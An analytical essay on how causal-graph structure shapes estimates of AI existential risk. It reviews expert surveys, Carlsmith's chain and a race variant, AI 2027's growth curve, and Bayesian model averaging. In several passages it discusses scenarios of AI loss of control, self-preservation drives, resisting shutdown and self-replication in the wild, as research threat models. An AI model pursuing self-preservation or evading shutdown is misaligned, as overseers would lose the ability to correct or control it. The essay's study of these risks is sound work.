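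This shows that experts have different priorities, which they could have even if they agreed on the graph. The list of 24 risks mixes causes with their effects. For example, it includes competition between developers, which matters because it leads them to release unsafe systems. An expert who picks competition and one who picks dangerous capabilities may be choosing different variables in the same graph. Conversely, experts rating the same risk may have pictured different causal pathways to the catastrophic threshold, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

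In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) came closer to asking about individual arrows. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.) He asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how much they agreed with nine statements. Thirty-seven percent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. People who expected tools also tended to trust the off switch and to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks, a cluster of views Field calls "AI as controllable tool". People in the opposing cluster see AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

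Somebody in the first cluster would draw a graph that leaves out the AI's own goals as a cause of catastrophe, or one that includes them but adds a safeguard that always works, so the disagreement is about structure. But Field didn't ask for a numerical probability, so his survey can't show how much of the spread in P(doom) this disagreement explains. His sample is also small in the group that matters most. About a tenth of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and only 9% of the respondents, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers. Those ten rejected the statement about the off switch much more firmly than the academics did (an average of 1.29 against 2.93 on a five-point scale).

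Field suggests that skeptics may simply not know the safety literature. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random, including an ordinary news article for comparison, and opinions barely changed. One short text is a weak test, but the result doesn't favour his explanation.

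The best evidence on where the arguments diverge comes from recorded conversations. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into premises, including unstated ones. It then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified the premises on which each pair first diverged. Averaged over the pairs, 40.1% of these root disagreements were about what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about present facts and 11.1% were about values. Facts made up about 39% of the premises, so the speakers disagreed about them much less than that share would suggest.

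Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientists at opposite ends of the debate, both regard extinction as unacceptable, for example. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure by one of them. Recovery is also the question on which Carlsmith and Soares disagree.

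The 40.1% is an inexact measure of structural disagreement, because Koçak and colleagues count any claim about how causes lead to consequences as causal, and two people can accept the same arrow while disagreeing about its strength. Their method also compares only optimists with pessimists, so it would never pair two pessimists, such as one who fears a sudden takeover and one who fears a slow erosion of institutions. Podcast guests also aren't a random sample of experts, although Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured debate between opposing experts led to the same diagnosis.

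Language models show very little of this disagreement. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, and loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of their answers. The models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that one pathway dominates.

### Rebuilding the chain as a race

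To measure how much a structural disagreement changes an estimate, someone has to change the structure and keep the inputs fixed. A health economist tried this in a 2023 essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. He had already searched the online forums where people discuss the subject and found eleven models he could replicate. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews of Carlsmith that put different numbers on the same six steps.

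Carlsmith's chain estimates the probability that AI gets through every step to catastrophe. The health economist thought it was better to ask whether AI gets there before something else prevents it. If researchers solve alignment first, or a pandemic wipes out humanity first, an AI catastrophe can no longer occur. So he gave each step a duration as well as a probability, and let whichever of three processes finished first decide the outcome: AI moving toward catastrophe, researchers working toward alignment, and other disasters such as nuclear war or a permanent global dictatorship.

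His inputs came mostly from his 2022 survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. The 14 who considered themselves experts, fully or marginally, gave higher estimates than the rest, and nearly all of the gap came from a single step, which again concerned recovery. Non-experts put the chance of stopping a misbehaving AI before it disempowered humanity at about 50%, while experts put it at 25%.

For the race he fixed the probability of each step at the survey's average and drew the dates at random from the answers, repeating the simulation thousands of times. The original chain gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The race gave 6.7%. In other words, something else came first in about a third of the simulated futures where the AI would otherwise have caused a catastrophe. (At one point his text calls this change an increase, but his figures and the rest of the essay make clear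 that the risk falls.)

The result depends on the spread of the dates. The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only those medians, alignment is always solved a few years after the catastrophe. But about 20% of the answers put alignment strictly before catastrophe, and the random draws include those answers.

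Much of the probability moved to the other disasters, so humanity's chance of a good outcome rose by less than the 3.1-point drop in AI risk. The race is more informative about timing, since moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe. That is about a tenth of a percentage point per year of delay, although he doubted that his model could support such a precise figure.

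He acknowledges that the race model treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk entirely, when it may come in stages or only reduce the danger. Money or expertise may also limit progress more than time does. Governments might react to the risk by speeding up or slowing down alignment research, which neither model can represent. He points out that Carlsmith's chain avoids some of these problems because it is less specific, which also makes it less likely to give a precise but wrong answer.

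Another reason for caution is that the direction of the change was certain before the simulation ran. The race keeps the chain's requirement that AI reach the end and adds the requirement that it get there first. Adding a condition can't make an event more likely, so the only finding is how far the probability fell.

The inputs also differed somewhat, because the race needs dates and the probabilities of other disasters, which the chain doesn't use. Some respondents may have already allowed for the race in their answers. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in time would naturally give low probabilities to the later steps, and the race would then lower the estimate again for the same reason. If many people answered like that, the true effect of the new structure is smaller than a third.

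### Changing only the numbers

In an earlier essay, the same health economist kept the chain and varied only the parameters. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to explain why nobody has detected alien civilizations. For each step he picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the answers together, and he repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. He summarized them as a 1.6% risk, compared with 18.7% when he ignored the uncertainty, and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

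Most of that drop comes from a change in the kind of average. Suppose a chain has two steps, and for each step half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. Random draws give products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, all equally often. Their ordinary average is 25%, the same as multiplying the two average answers of 50%. The two results always match when the draws are independent, so spreading out the numbers doesn't change the ordinary average. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results more influence. In this example it would be 12.5%.

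A policymaker who wants the overall probability of catastrophe needs the ordinary average. In the essay, that average stayed near the 15% that the contest's funder had taken as its central estimate. The method does show how unevenly the risk could be spread. If the draws represent real possibilities, most of the danger lies in a minority of very dangerous worlds, and it would be useful to learn whether we are in one.

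Drawing each answer at random from a different person also makes a structural assumption, that a person's answers to different questions are unrelated. But a respondent who thinks alignment is hard may think containment is hard too, perhaps because she expects AI to improve quickly. In the two-step example, if the same people give both of the high answers, the products are 1% and 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%.

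A commenter on the essay raised a more basic objection. A model in which many things must all go wrong will produce low estimates however uncertain its inputs are, so the result may reflect the choice of model more than the state of the world. The two-step example supports this. Three of the four equally likely results are below 10% with an AND gate, but the same answers give 19%, 91%, 91% and 99% with an OR gate. The same survey would suggest that we probably live in a high-risk world.

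The health economist agreed that the total risk from AI is substantially higher than 1.6%, but he wasn't sure that a better structure would raise the particular risk he had estimated. If AI is easy to misuse, for example, people might cause a catastrophe with it before it escaped their control. The commenter replied that he had meant takeover by misaligned AI, and that he would find specific arguments about how events would unfold much more persuasive than models based on surveys. The commenter was right on the narrow point about the method, because the random draws can't test whether six things really have to go wrong.

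### The growth curve in AI 2027

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have structures too. *AI 2027* is a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. Its timeline depends partly on how quickly AI's "time horizon" grows. The time horizon is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time if growth is exponential, and less time than the one before if growth is superexponential.

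Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon is one hour today and the next doubling takes six months. Reaching 1,024 hours, about half a working year, requires ten doublings. That takes five years if every doubling takes six months, but three years and three months if each takes 10% less time than the last. At five years, when the exponential curve reaches 1,024 hours, the accelerating curve has gone to infinity. After the first three doublings, though, the two differ by less than two months, so a short record of past progress can't settle which one is right.

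titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the roughly 300 lines of code behind the forecast and argued, among much else, that the case for the superexponential curve was weak. This is the same commenter who found the missing premise in Soares's argument. One of the forecasters replied that superexponential growth was plausible, and said he had given it a 45% probability in the original model, before allowing for AI that speeds up its own research. He also thought a flawed model was worth publishing if it was the least bad one available, because other people could then see where the dates came from and improve on them. That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but it does nothing to support the curve. Eli Lifland, a member of the *AI 2027* team, released a revised version on 8 June 2025, and titotal thought it answered some of the objections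 but left most of them standing.

*The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the dispute, describes testing the effect of this assumption directly by setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero in the simulation. In the invented example, the same change delays the 1,024-hour mark by 21 months. Comparing finished forecasts is less reliable. Another forecaster used the time-horizon data to reach a median date of 2030, with less than a 10% chance of 2027, but that forecast also differed from *AI 2027* in other ways. Its author conceded that it allowed for too little uncertainty about which type of curve to fit.

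A structural choice that greatly changes the estimated dates may have little effect on the estimated risk. In the race model, each year of delay lowered the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, so 21 months would lower it by less than 0.2 points. Someone who thinks the extra time would be used much better than the race model assumes would get a larger reduction, but would have to defend it with a different model of alignment research.

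### How far structure moves an estimate

Replacing the chain with a race lowered the estimate by about a third, while using Carlsmith's high values for his six probabilities raised his own result from about 5% to about 40%. In this case, uncertainty about the numbers mattered far more than the change in structure. But the race only adds competitors, and still requires every one of Carlsmith's steps to go wrong. Reversing the gate, as Soares does, changes the effect of every input at once, and nearly tripled the probability of catastrophe in the earlier example of six 80% steps.

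Neither figure is representative of structural changes in general. The health economist looked for an assumption that would make a large difference, and he presents the result as a proof by example. Someone looking for a higher estimate could have found an example too. Suppose out-of-control AI could also cause a catastrophe from inside a developer's own offices, without the deployment that the chain requires, and that this route has an independent 5% probability. Adding it to the original chain raises the risk from 9.8% to 14.3%. Adding competitors always lowers the estimate for AI and adding routes always raises it, so the direction of the change depends on which the modeler chooses to add.

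A fairer test would have several teams build graphs separately from the same evidence and commit to them before seeing any results. Even then, the teams could not vary the structure alone, because a new variable needs new numbers, and experts may mean something different by the old numbers once the graph has changed.

The change in the estimate is also a poor guide to how much the structure matters for a decision. The chain and the race differ by about three percentage points, which is small compared with the disagreement among experts. But the chain contains no dates other than its fixed 2070 deadline, so a ten-year delay in building advanced AI doesn't change its estimate unless the modeler adjusts the probabilities by hand. In the race, the same delay raises humanity's chance of a good future by about one percentage point.

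## Bayesian model averaging across causal graphs

An analyst who cannot choose between several plausible graphs can use Bayesian model averaging. She gives each graph a probability of being correct and averages their predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, recommend this over the habit of selecting one model and proceeding as if it had generated the data. They argue that the habit leads to overconfident conclusions and to decisions that are riskier than people think.

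### The calculation, step by step

The analyst starts with a list of candidate graphs and a question about an intervention, such as how likely a catastrophe is if a developer releases a new AI system. In graph 1, a catastrophe happens only if several safeguards all fail, and the risk after release is 2%. In graph 2, any one failure is enough, and the risk is 60%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each prediction is written P(Y | do(X = x), G), where Y is the outcome, do(X = x) is the intervention and G is the graph.

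Next she gives each graph a prior weight, P(G), which is her probability that it is correct before she looks at the evidence. The weights have to add up to 1. If she thinks the two graphs are equally likely, the averaged risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 60% = 31%.

She then brings in the evidence, D. Say that over the past year several safeguards failed on earlier systems and no serious harm followed. The likelihood P(D | G) is the probability that graph G gave to this evidence in advance. Graph 1 leads her to expect such a year, so its likelihood is 0.8, while graph 2 makes it more surprising, at 0.3. Most graphs also have parameters she is unsure of, written θ (theta), and the likelihood is then an average over them:

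P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | G, θ) P(θ | G) dθ

Here P(θ | G) is how plausible she found each set of parameter values before the evidence, if G is correct, and the integral uses these plausibilities as weights to average over all the sets. Averaging penalizes needless complexity because a graph with many adjustable parameters can fit almost any evidence at some setting, but most of its settings fit badly and lower the average.

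Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights:

P(G | D) = P(D | G) P(G) / Σ P(D | G′) P(G′)

The sum Σ runs over every candidate graph G′, which makes the new weights add up to 1. Graph 1 gets 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73, and graph 2 gets the remaining 0.27. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so 0.08 and 0.03 would give the same weights.

The last step is the weighted sum of the predictions:

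P(Y | do(X = x), D) = Σ P(G | D) P(Y | do(X = x), G, D)

Each prediction is conditioned on D because the evidence can also change the parameters within a graph. If the evidence leaves the 2% and 60% predictions unchanged, the average is 0.73 × 2% + 0.27 × 60%, or about 18%.

Graph 2 accounts for more than 16 of those 18 points, although it is now the less likely graph. Starting from equal weights, the analyst would need evidence at least 57 times as likely under graph 1 as under graph 2 to bring the average below 3%.

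Horii (2021), in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Causality Estimation and its Approximation*, proves that this kind of average minimizes expected squared error when estimating an intervention's mean effect. An analyst who wanted to minimize expected absolute error would instead report 2% here, because graph 1 has more than half the weight.

### Evidence that leaves the weights alone

The accidents shifted the weights because the two graphs assigned different probabilities to the accidents. But the chain and the fork from the first section (racing → safety effort → catastrophe, and racing ← safety effort → catastrophe) fit passive data equally well, so if they start with equal weights, passive data won't change those weights. The analyst's estimate of the risk after a treaty that stops the race therefore stays at 10.25%, halfway between the chain's 8% and the fork's 12.5%.

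Ni warns that if an analyst sets the parameter priors separately for two equivalent graphs, their averaged likelihoods can differ, and the analyst may mistake the difference for evidence about which way an arrow points. Suppose the graphs contain only racing and safety effort, and every probability in their tables has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The analyst observes two cases of racing, one with low safety effort and one with high. The averaged likelihood is 1/18 if the arrow runs from racing to effort and 1/24 if it runs the other way, so equal starting weights on the graphs become 57% and 43% purely because of the priors. Statisticians have worked out matching priors that prevent this, but using priors that look the same for both graphs, as in this example, doesn't guarantee that they match.

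*The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) studies two variables joined by an arrow and shows that, however much observational data is collected, the weight on the true direction never approaches 1 but settles at a level fixed by the priors. Experiments quickly distinguish the two directions, but they are rarely possible for AI catastrophe, so the priors matter a great deal. Where those priors could come from is a separate question.

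### How much of the uncertainty comes from the graphs

An average of 18% gives no hint of how far apart the two graphs are. The variance does, and it splits into two parts:

Var(τ | D) = E_G[Var(τ | G, D)] + Var_G[E(τ | G, D)]

Here τ (tau) is the quantity the analyst wants to know, the risk after release. E is an average, and Var is a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The subscript G marks an average or variance over the graphs, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The first term is therefore the average uncertainty within a graph, which comes from not knowing its parameters exactly. The second is how much the graphs' best estimates differ.

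Suppose the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1 percentage point within graph 1 and 10 points within graph 2. The within-graph part of the variance is 0.73 × 1² + 0.27 × 10², or about 28. The two graphs' predictions differ by 58 points, so the between-graph part is 0.73 × 0.27 × 58², or about 667. Thus 96% of the variance comes from not knowing which graph is right. If the analyst learned every parameter in both graphs exactly, the overall standard deviation would fall only from 26.4 points to 25.8.

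If she had selected graph 1 as the likelier one, she would have reported a risk of 2%, plus or minus one percentage point. Ni makes the same criticism of any analysis that depends on one selected graph, because it omits the entire second term. Reporting the average with its variance is more honest, but a reader still can't learn from the variance that the risk is probably near 2% or near 60% and almost certainly not near 18%.

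### When there are too many graphs to list

Summing over two graphs takes a minute, but summing over every possible graph of six variables involves nearly four million terms. In the mid-1990s, David Madigan and Jeremy York addressed this by sampling the graphs instead of listing them, and Nir Friedman and Daphne Koller developed the approach further in 2003.

A sampler of this kind starts from any graph and proposes a small change, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow. It always accepts a change that makes the graph more probable and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable (with an adjustment if the reverse change is more or less likely to be proposed). After many steps, it has visited each graph roughly in proportion to its posterior weight. The analyst can then compute the effect of do(X = x) in the graph visited at each step and take an ordinary average.

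Plausible graphs may lie far apart, with only implausible ones in between, so the sampler gets stuck near one of them. One remedy is to sample orderings of the variables, from causes to effects, and fill in the arrows afterwards. Five variables have only 120 orderings, compared with 29,281 possible graphs. But some graphs fit more orderings than others. The chain fits one ordering and the fork fits two, because racing and catastrophe can follow safety effort in either order. A sampler that weights all orderings equally therefore gives the fork twice the chain's prior weight.

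*Towards Scalable Bayesian Learning of Causal DAGs* (Viinikka, Pensar and colleagues, 2020) avoids this bias by sorting the variables into layers. The first layer contains the variables without parents, the second contains those that have no parents left once the first layer is removed, and so on. Every graph has exactly one such arrangement. The method also limits each variable to a list of around 15 possible parents, which excludes any graph that needs a parent outside the list. Methods with firm accuracy guarantees had handled only about 25 variables, and these shortcuts extend the approach to larger problems.

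Horii uses a different method when the analyst knows which way every possible arrow would point but not which arrows exist. With five possible arrows, there are 2⁵ = 32 graphs. Horii replaces them with one graph containing all five arrows and gives each arrow's strength a prior that puts positive probability on exactly zero. Averaging over this single graph gives the same answer as averaging over all 32. The statistician who called structure just another parameter was therefore right about missing arrows. The method can't handle uncertainty about an arrow's direction, because it needs the directions in advance.

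Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, predict the effects of interventions without first inferring a graph. They generate many artificial datasets from known graphs, work out what an intervention would do in each, and train a neural network to predict that result from the observational data alone. Under ideal conditions, the network learns the prediction averaged across graphs, and in their tests it outperformed several methods that handle the graphs explicitly. The choice of training graphs implicitly sets the prior weights. Because the network returns only the average, it is a poor tool for finding out which graph is behind a worrying estimate.

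Analysts often want to publish a single summary graph as well. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) gives each arrow its average strength. This describes individual arrows sensibly but can misstate an effect that passes through several of them. Suppose one graph has two arrows in a row, each of strength 1, and an equally likely graph has neither. The effects are 1 and 0, so the average effect is 0.5, but the averaged arrows each have strength 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.25. *cyclinbayes* (2026), a software package, instead picks the graph that differs least, on average, from the sampled graphs, so the summary is a graph that someone could believe.

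Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle, because work on AI risk usually involves only a handful of graphs. Deciding what to do with the average is harder.

### Averaging or picking the likeliest graph

Kaptein compares two ways of making a decision under structural uncertainty. In model selection, the decision-maker finds the graph with the highest posterior weight and takes the action that is best if that graph is correct. In model averaging, she chooses the action a that minimises

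Σ P(G | D) × E[L(a, G, θ) | G, D]

where L(a, G, θ) is the loss from taking action a if the true graph is G with parameters θ.

In his job-training example, the graph in which training leads to employment has a weight of 60%. Some invented figures show how the two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose expanding the program costs $3 million and brings $4 million in benefits if training works, and nothing otherwise. A decision-maker who uses selection treats the 60% graph as certain and expands the program. With averaging, the expected benefit is 0.6 × $4 million = $2.4 million, which is less than the cost, so the decision-maker leaves the program as it is.

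Kaptein identifies three conditions under which averaging is worthwhile. First, there must be real doubt about which graph is correct. If one graph had a 95% probability, the expected benefit would be $3.8 million and both rules would expand. Second, the graphs must imply effects that differ enough to change the best action. Third, a wrong action must cause a large loss.

These conditions are reasonable, but they don't guarantee a gain. If the benefit were $10 million, the graphs would still favor opposite actions and the stakes would be higher, yet both rules would lead to expansion at 60%. Kaptein's lower bound on the saving from averaging is the product of the sensitivity of the loss, the distance between the two best actions, the smaller weight, and the chance that selection picks the wrong graph. Here the bound is 3 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.4, or $0.48 million. The true saving is zero because both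 rules lead to the same action, so the bound can't hold in general. For a yes-or-no decision, averaging helps only when the doubt is large enough to reverse the choice.

He also proves that averaging gives the lowest expected loss given the data, and the lowest loss on average over repeated draws of the graph, the parameters and the data. Both results require the loss to vary continuously with the action and the range of possible actions to be limited. They also assume that the true graph is on the list and that the analyst's prior weights match the actual frequencies with which graphs and parameters arise.

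Under those assumptions the first theorem is close to a definition, since the averaging rule already chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Kaptein calls the second result "frequentist", which usually implies a guarantee that doesn't depend on priors. But this result averages loss over graphs drawn from the prior, a quantity Horii calls by its more usual name, Bayes risk. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that model averaging does well under any particular graph. This is a limitation for AI catastrophe, because there is only one world, with one true graph, so losses can't even out over many worlds.

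### What the simulations found

Kaptein tested the two rules on artificial data. In each run, a coin flip decided whether X caused Y or Y caused X, and the computer generated 10, 50, 100 or 500 observations. The data had either a curved relationship or noise that grew with the cause, because such irregularities let software infer a direction. One inference method fitted a flexible curve in each direction and checked which direction left errors that looked independent of the supposed cause. The other combined a similar check with a measure of how well a simpler curve fitted. Kaptein applied each method to 100 random resamples of the data and used the share favouring X → Y as that graph's weight.

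The decision-maker then chose how strongly to act on X. The ideal action matched the size of X's effect on Y, reduced somewhat by a penalty on large actions. If Y caused X, the ideal action was zero. Kaptein repeated every combination of settings 100 times, for 6,400 runs in all, and subtracted the loss under averaging from the loss under selection, so a positive number means that averaging did better.

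| Runs | Flexible-curve method | Simpler regression method |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.144 | 0.062 |
| Large causal effect | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| Small causal effect | 0.137 | 0.023 |
| Low cost of acting | 0.186 | 0.083 |
| High cost of acting | 0.103 | 0.041 |

Averaging did better in every row, by 0.103 overall. Its advantage shrank by roughly 0.05 between 10 observations and 500, as expected if more data settles the causal direction. The advantage also varied widely between runs. With the flexible-curve method, the standard deviation was 0.325, more than twice the average gain.

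The size of averaging's advantage is doubtful, because the printed scoring formula seems to penalize large actions twice. It measures the distance from an ideal action that has already been reduced to account for the cost of acting, then adds that cost again. For example, with a true effect of 2, a high cost and a weight of 60% on the correct graph, selection takes exactly the ideal action, 0.71, and gets a loss of 0.46. Averaging takes 0.43, which is too small, but gets a loss of only 0.21. At the low cost, selection correctly gets the lower loss in the same case, 0.28 against 0.32 for averaging. Averaging also did better in the low-cost runs, so it probably does have some advantage.

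The set-up was favourable in other ways too. One of the two candidate graphs was always correct, each was correct half the time, and the data had the irregularities that the methods are designed to detect. Kaptein left out yes-or-no causes, which are common in AI risk models, because he knows of no method that estimates the weights well for them.

Averaging can help less on real data. In one example from Hoeting and colleagues, statistical models sorted patients with a liver disease into risk groups. In a comment on the article, the statistician David Draper calculated that 81% of the patients whom averaging placed in the high-risk group had died, compared with 72% for the single most probable model. Each figure had a margin of five or six points, and he called the result "hardly a rousing victory". The models differed in which measurements they used to predict deaths, and Draper expected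 little gain from averaging when there were hundreds of patients and only a few dozen measurements. By Kaptein's second condition, averaging is more promising for graphs that put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and 60%, provided that somebody can defend the weights.

### Averaging losses and averaging actions

Averaging the *losses* of each possible action is different from averaging the *actions* that the graphs recommend, though the two are easy to confuse. When Kaptein introduces the job-training example, he describes weighting the two recommended policies by 0.6 and 0.4, which would mean carrying out 60% of the expansion. With a cost of $3 million and a possible benefit of $4 million for the full expansion, a 60% expansion loses $0.36 million on average, while leaving the program alone loses nothing. His formula averages losses, so it gives the better answer, which is to leave the program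 alone.

The difference disappears in his simulations because the loss is a squared distance plus a squared cost, with the same curvature under both graphs. The action with the lowest averaged loss is therefore the weighted average of the two best actions. If overshooting increased the loss more under one graph than under the other, that action would differ from the weighted average.

The distinction also changes what we should conclude from an example that Kaptein presents as a failure of averaging. The loss is zero if the absolute value of the effect times the action exceeds a threshold, and very large otherwise. The two graphs are about equally likely and imply effects of opposite signs. Kaptein suggests that averaging may then lead to an action near zero, which results in the large loss whichever graph is true, while acting on one selected graph may avoid that loss.

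Put in numbers, though, an effect of +2 or −2 with a threshold of 1 means that an action of 1 clears the threshold under *both* graphs. Its averaged loss is zero, so a decision-maker who minimises averaged loss would choose it, or another action at least as good. The action near zero comes from averaging +1 and −1, or from averaging the two effects before choosing. Even if the sign counted, so that only +1 worked under one graph and only −1 under the other, averaging the losses would favour whichever had the likelier graph behind it. It would never choose zero, which fails under both. (The loss in this example also jumps at the threshold, so it falls outside the theorems anyway.)

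Averaging losses can still fail if the weights are wrong, as Kaptein says. If the evidence justified 90% confidence that training works, expansion would be worth $3.6 million and the agency should go ahead. An agency that mistakenly used 60% would reject the expansion if it averaged, but accept it if it picked the more likely graph.

The developer deciding whether to release its AI system faces the same choice of method. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units, and holding the system back removes the risk but loses 10 units of benefits. Graph 1 has a weight of 0.73 and graph 2 a weight of 0.27. Under selection, the developer relies on graph 1, expects a loss of 2 from release and releases the system. Under averaging, it expects a loss of about 18 from release and holds the system back, as it would whenever graph 2 had a weight above about 14%. Averaging the actions would mean releasing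 the system to 73% of customers. If a single copy is enough to cause the catastrophe, the whole risk remains and 27% of the benefits are lost. The expected loss is then about 20.5, which is worse than either releasing the system fully or holding it back.

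## Where the weights come from, and graphs missing from the list

Whether the developer in the last example should release its system depends on the weight of graph 2. Somebody has to justify that weight without evidence from past AI catastrophes, because none have occurred.

If the graphs are observationally equivalent and their parameter priors match, passive data can't change their relative weights, so the choice between them depends on the prior weights. If one analyst starts at 90% for the chain and 10% for the fork, and a colleague starts with the reverse, both will still hold their starting weights after a century of perfect records, and neither will have made a mistake.

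Extra assumptions can break the tie, but they need as much justification as the prior weights would. Ni discusses the assumption that every variable contains the same amount of random noise. The variable that varies least must then come first in the causal order, because every later one combines its own noise with the effects of its causes. Ni warns that changing units can invalidate this assumption. Recording safety spending in thousands of dollars instead of dollars divides its variance by a million, which could make it look like the cause of everything else.

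### Experts, outside views and simplicity

An analyst could take the prior weights from a poll, giving graph 1 a weight of 70% if 70% of experts favour it. The result depends on whom she polls. In Field's survey, safety researchers trusted the off switch less than academics did, so polling more safety researchers would shift weight toward graphs without an off switch. Experts also read each other's work, so ten who agree may be repeating one argument.

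The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project lets users set the weights. Its interactive model combines an inside view with outside views. The inside view is Carlsmith's six steps, which estimate the risk from its causes, and the outside views judge AI by the record of comparable cases. Some comparisons suggest more danger, since humans have displaced many less intelligent species, and others suggest less, since past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong. Users rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the outside arguments point to catastrophe, then choose how much the inside view should count relative to them.

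A user might set the inside view at 9.15%, the median that the team calculated from Carlsmith's reviewers, and the outside view at 1%. A plain weighted average gives 7.1% if the inside view counts three times as much as the outside view, and 5.1% if the two count equally. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the outside views more influence than the team's default settings did.

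Both ratios depend mostly on the judgement of the person who picks them. The 9.15% median is also less representative than it looks, because it leaves out a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's six-step breakdown, and they are the people most likely to favour another graph. An outside view has no causal arrows for a policy to cut, so users have to decide separately whether the policy would change that part of the average. The team thought people should be uncertain whether catastrophe or survival requires many things to happen, but the only detailed causal structure in its model is Carlsmith's.

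The weights could also be based on simplicity. A modeler could halve a graph's prior weight for every arrow it contains, since each arrow is one more claim that could be false. The chain from racing to catastrophe has two arrows, and adding a direct arrow makes three, so the chain would get two-thirds of their combined weight. The averaged likelihood also penalizes complexity, but only when there are data, so it can't replace a simplicity prior.

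Counting arrows can't settle the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares, because changing an AND gate to an OR gate doesn't change the number of arrows. Counting steps doesn't help either, because Carlsmith stated his argument in both six steps and three, and people on both sides say the other side's outcome requires too many things to happen.

### What would change the forecasters' minds

That last point comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests ways of predicting events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing with the other side, and the median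 concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the study, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many who changed their estimates said the arguments they had heard were not the reason.

Misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of the gap, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. One concerned participant called the skeptics' thinking "default-success", in which many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group's thinking "default-failure", in which many things have to go right for it to survive. A poll of these 22 people would give each structure about half the weight, but only because the organizers recruited equal numbers from each side.

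The participants then looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. For each event, they gave its probability and their estimate of the risk if it happened, and the researchers calculated the estimate if it didn't. The question that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR (an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

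The study illustrates this with the pair of participants whose result was the median. The skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer turned out to be yes, they would say 0.22% and 30.5%, and the gap would grow to about 30 points. If it was no, they would say 0.196% and 19.4%, and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. They thought a yes had a 15% and a 31.5% chance respectively, which the study combines into 22%. On its calculation the expected gap is 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than at the start. (Redoing the sum with these rounded figures gives 21.7 points, so the reduction may be nearer 1 point than 1.2.)

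Even the best question would close only about a twentieth of the gap, and it would do so if the event it asks about did not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that 2030 is a long way from 2100, and that someone who starts at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. They may also have missed better questions, and they didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together.

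But the 5% measures how much committed people expect to change their views, and someone nearly certain of her graph will hardly change hers. An outsider undecided between the two sides could change her view much more. The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 1%. If we treat these as the likelihoods under the two groups' graphs, a yes would raise the outsider's weight on the concerned group's graph from 50% to 96%, and a no would lower it to 43%.

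By the same arithmetic, the skeptics seem to have given the other side's graph very little weight. If a typical skeptic had given it 1%, a yes would have raised that weight to 20% and her estimate of the risk to about 5%. The median skeptic said her estimate would rise only to 1%, which fits a starting weight below 0.2%. This estimate is rough because the medians come from different people.

It also treats each group as if everyone in it had the same graph, which they didn't. The concerned participants disagreed about whether a warning leads to a correction. Some would worry more after a yes, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Others would worry less, because tests good enough to reveal the danger by 2030 would leave time to respond.

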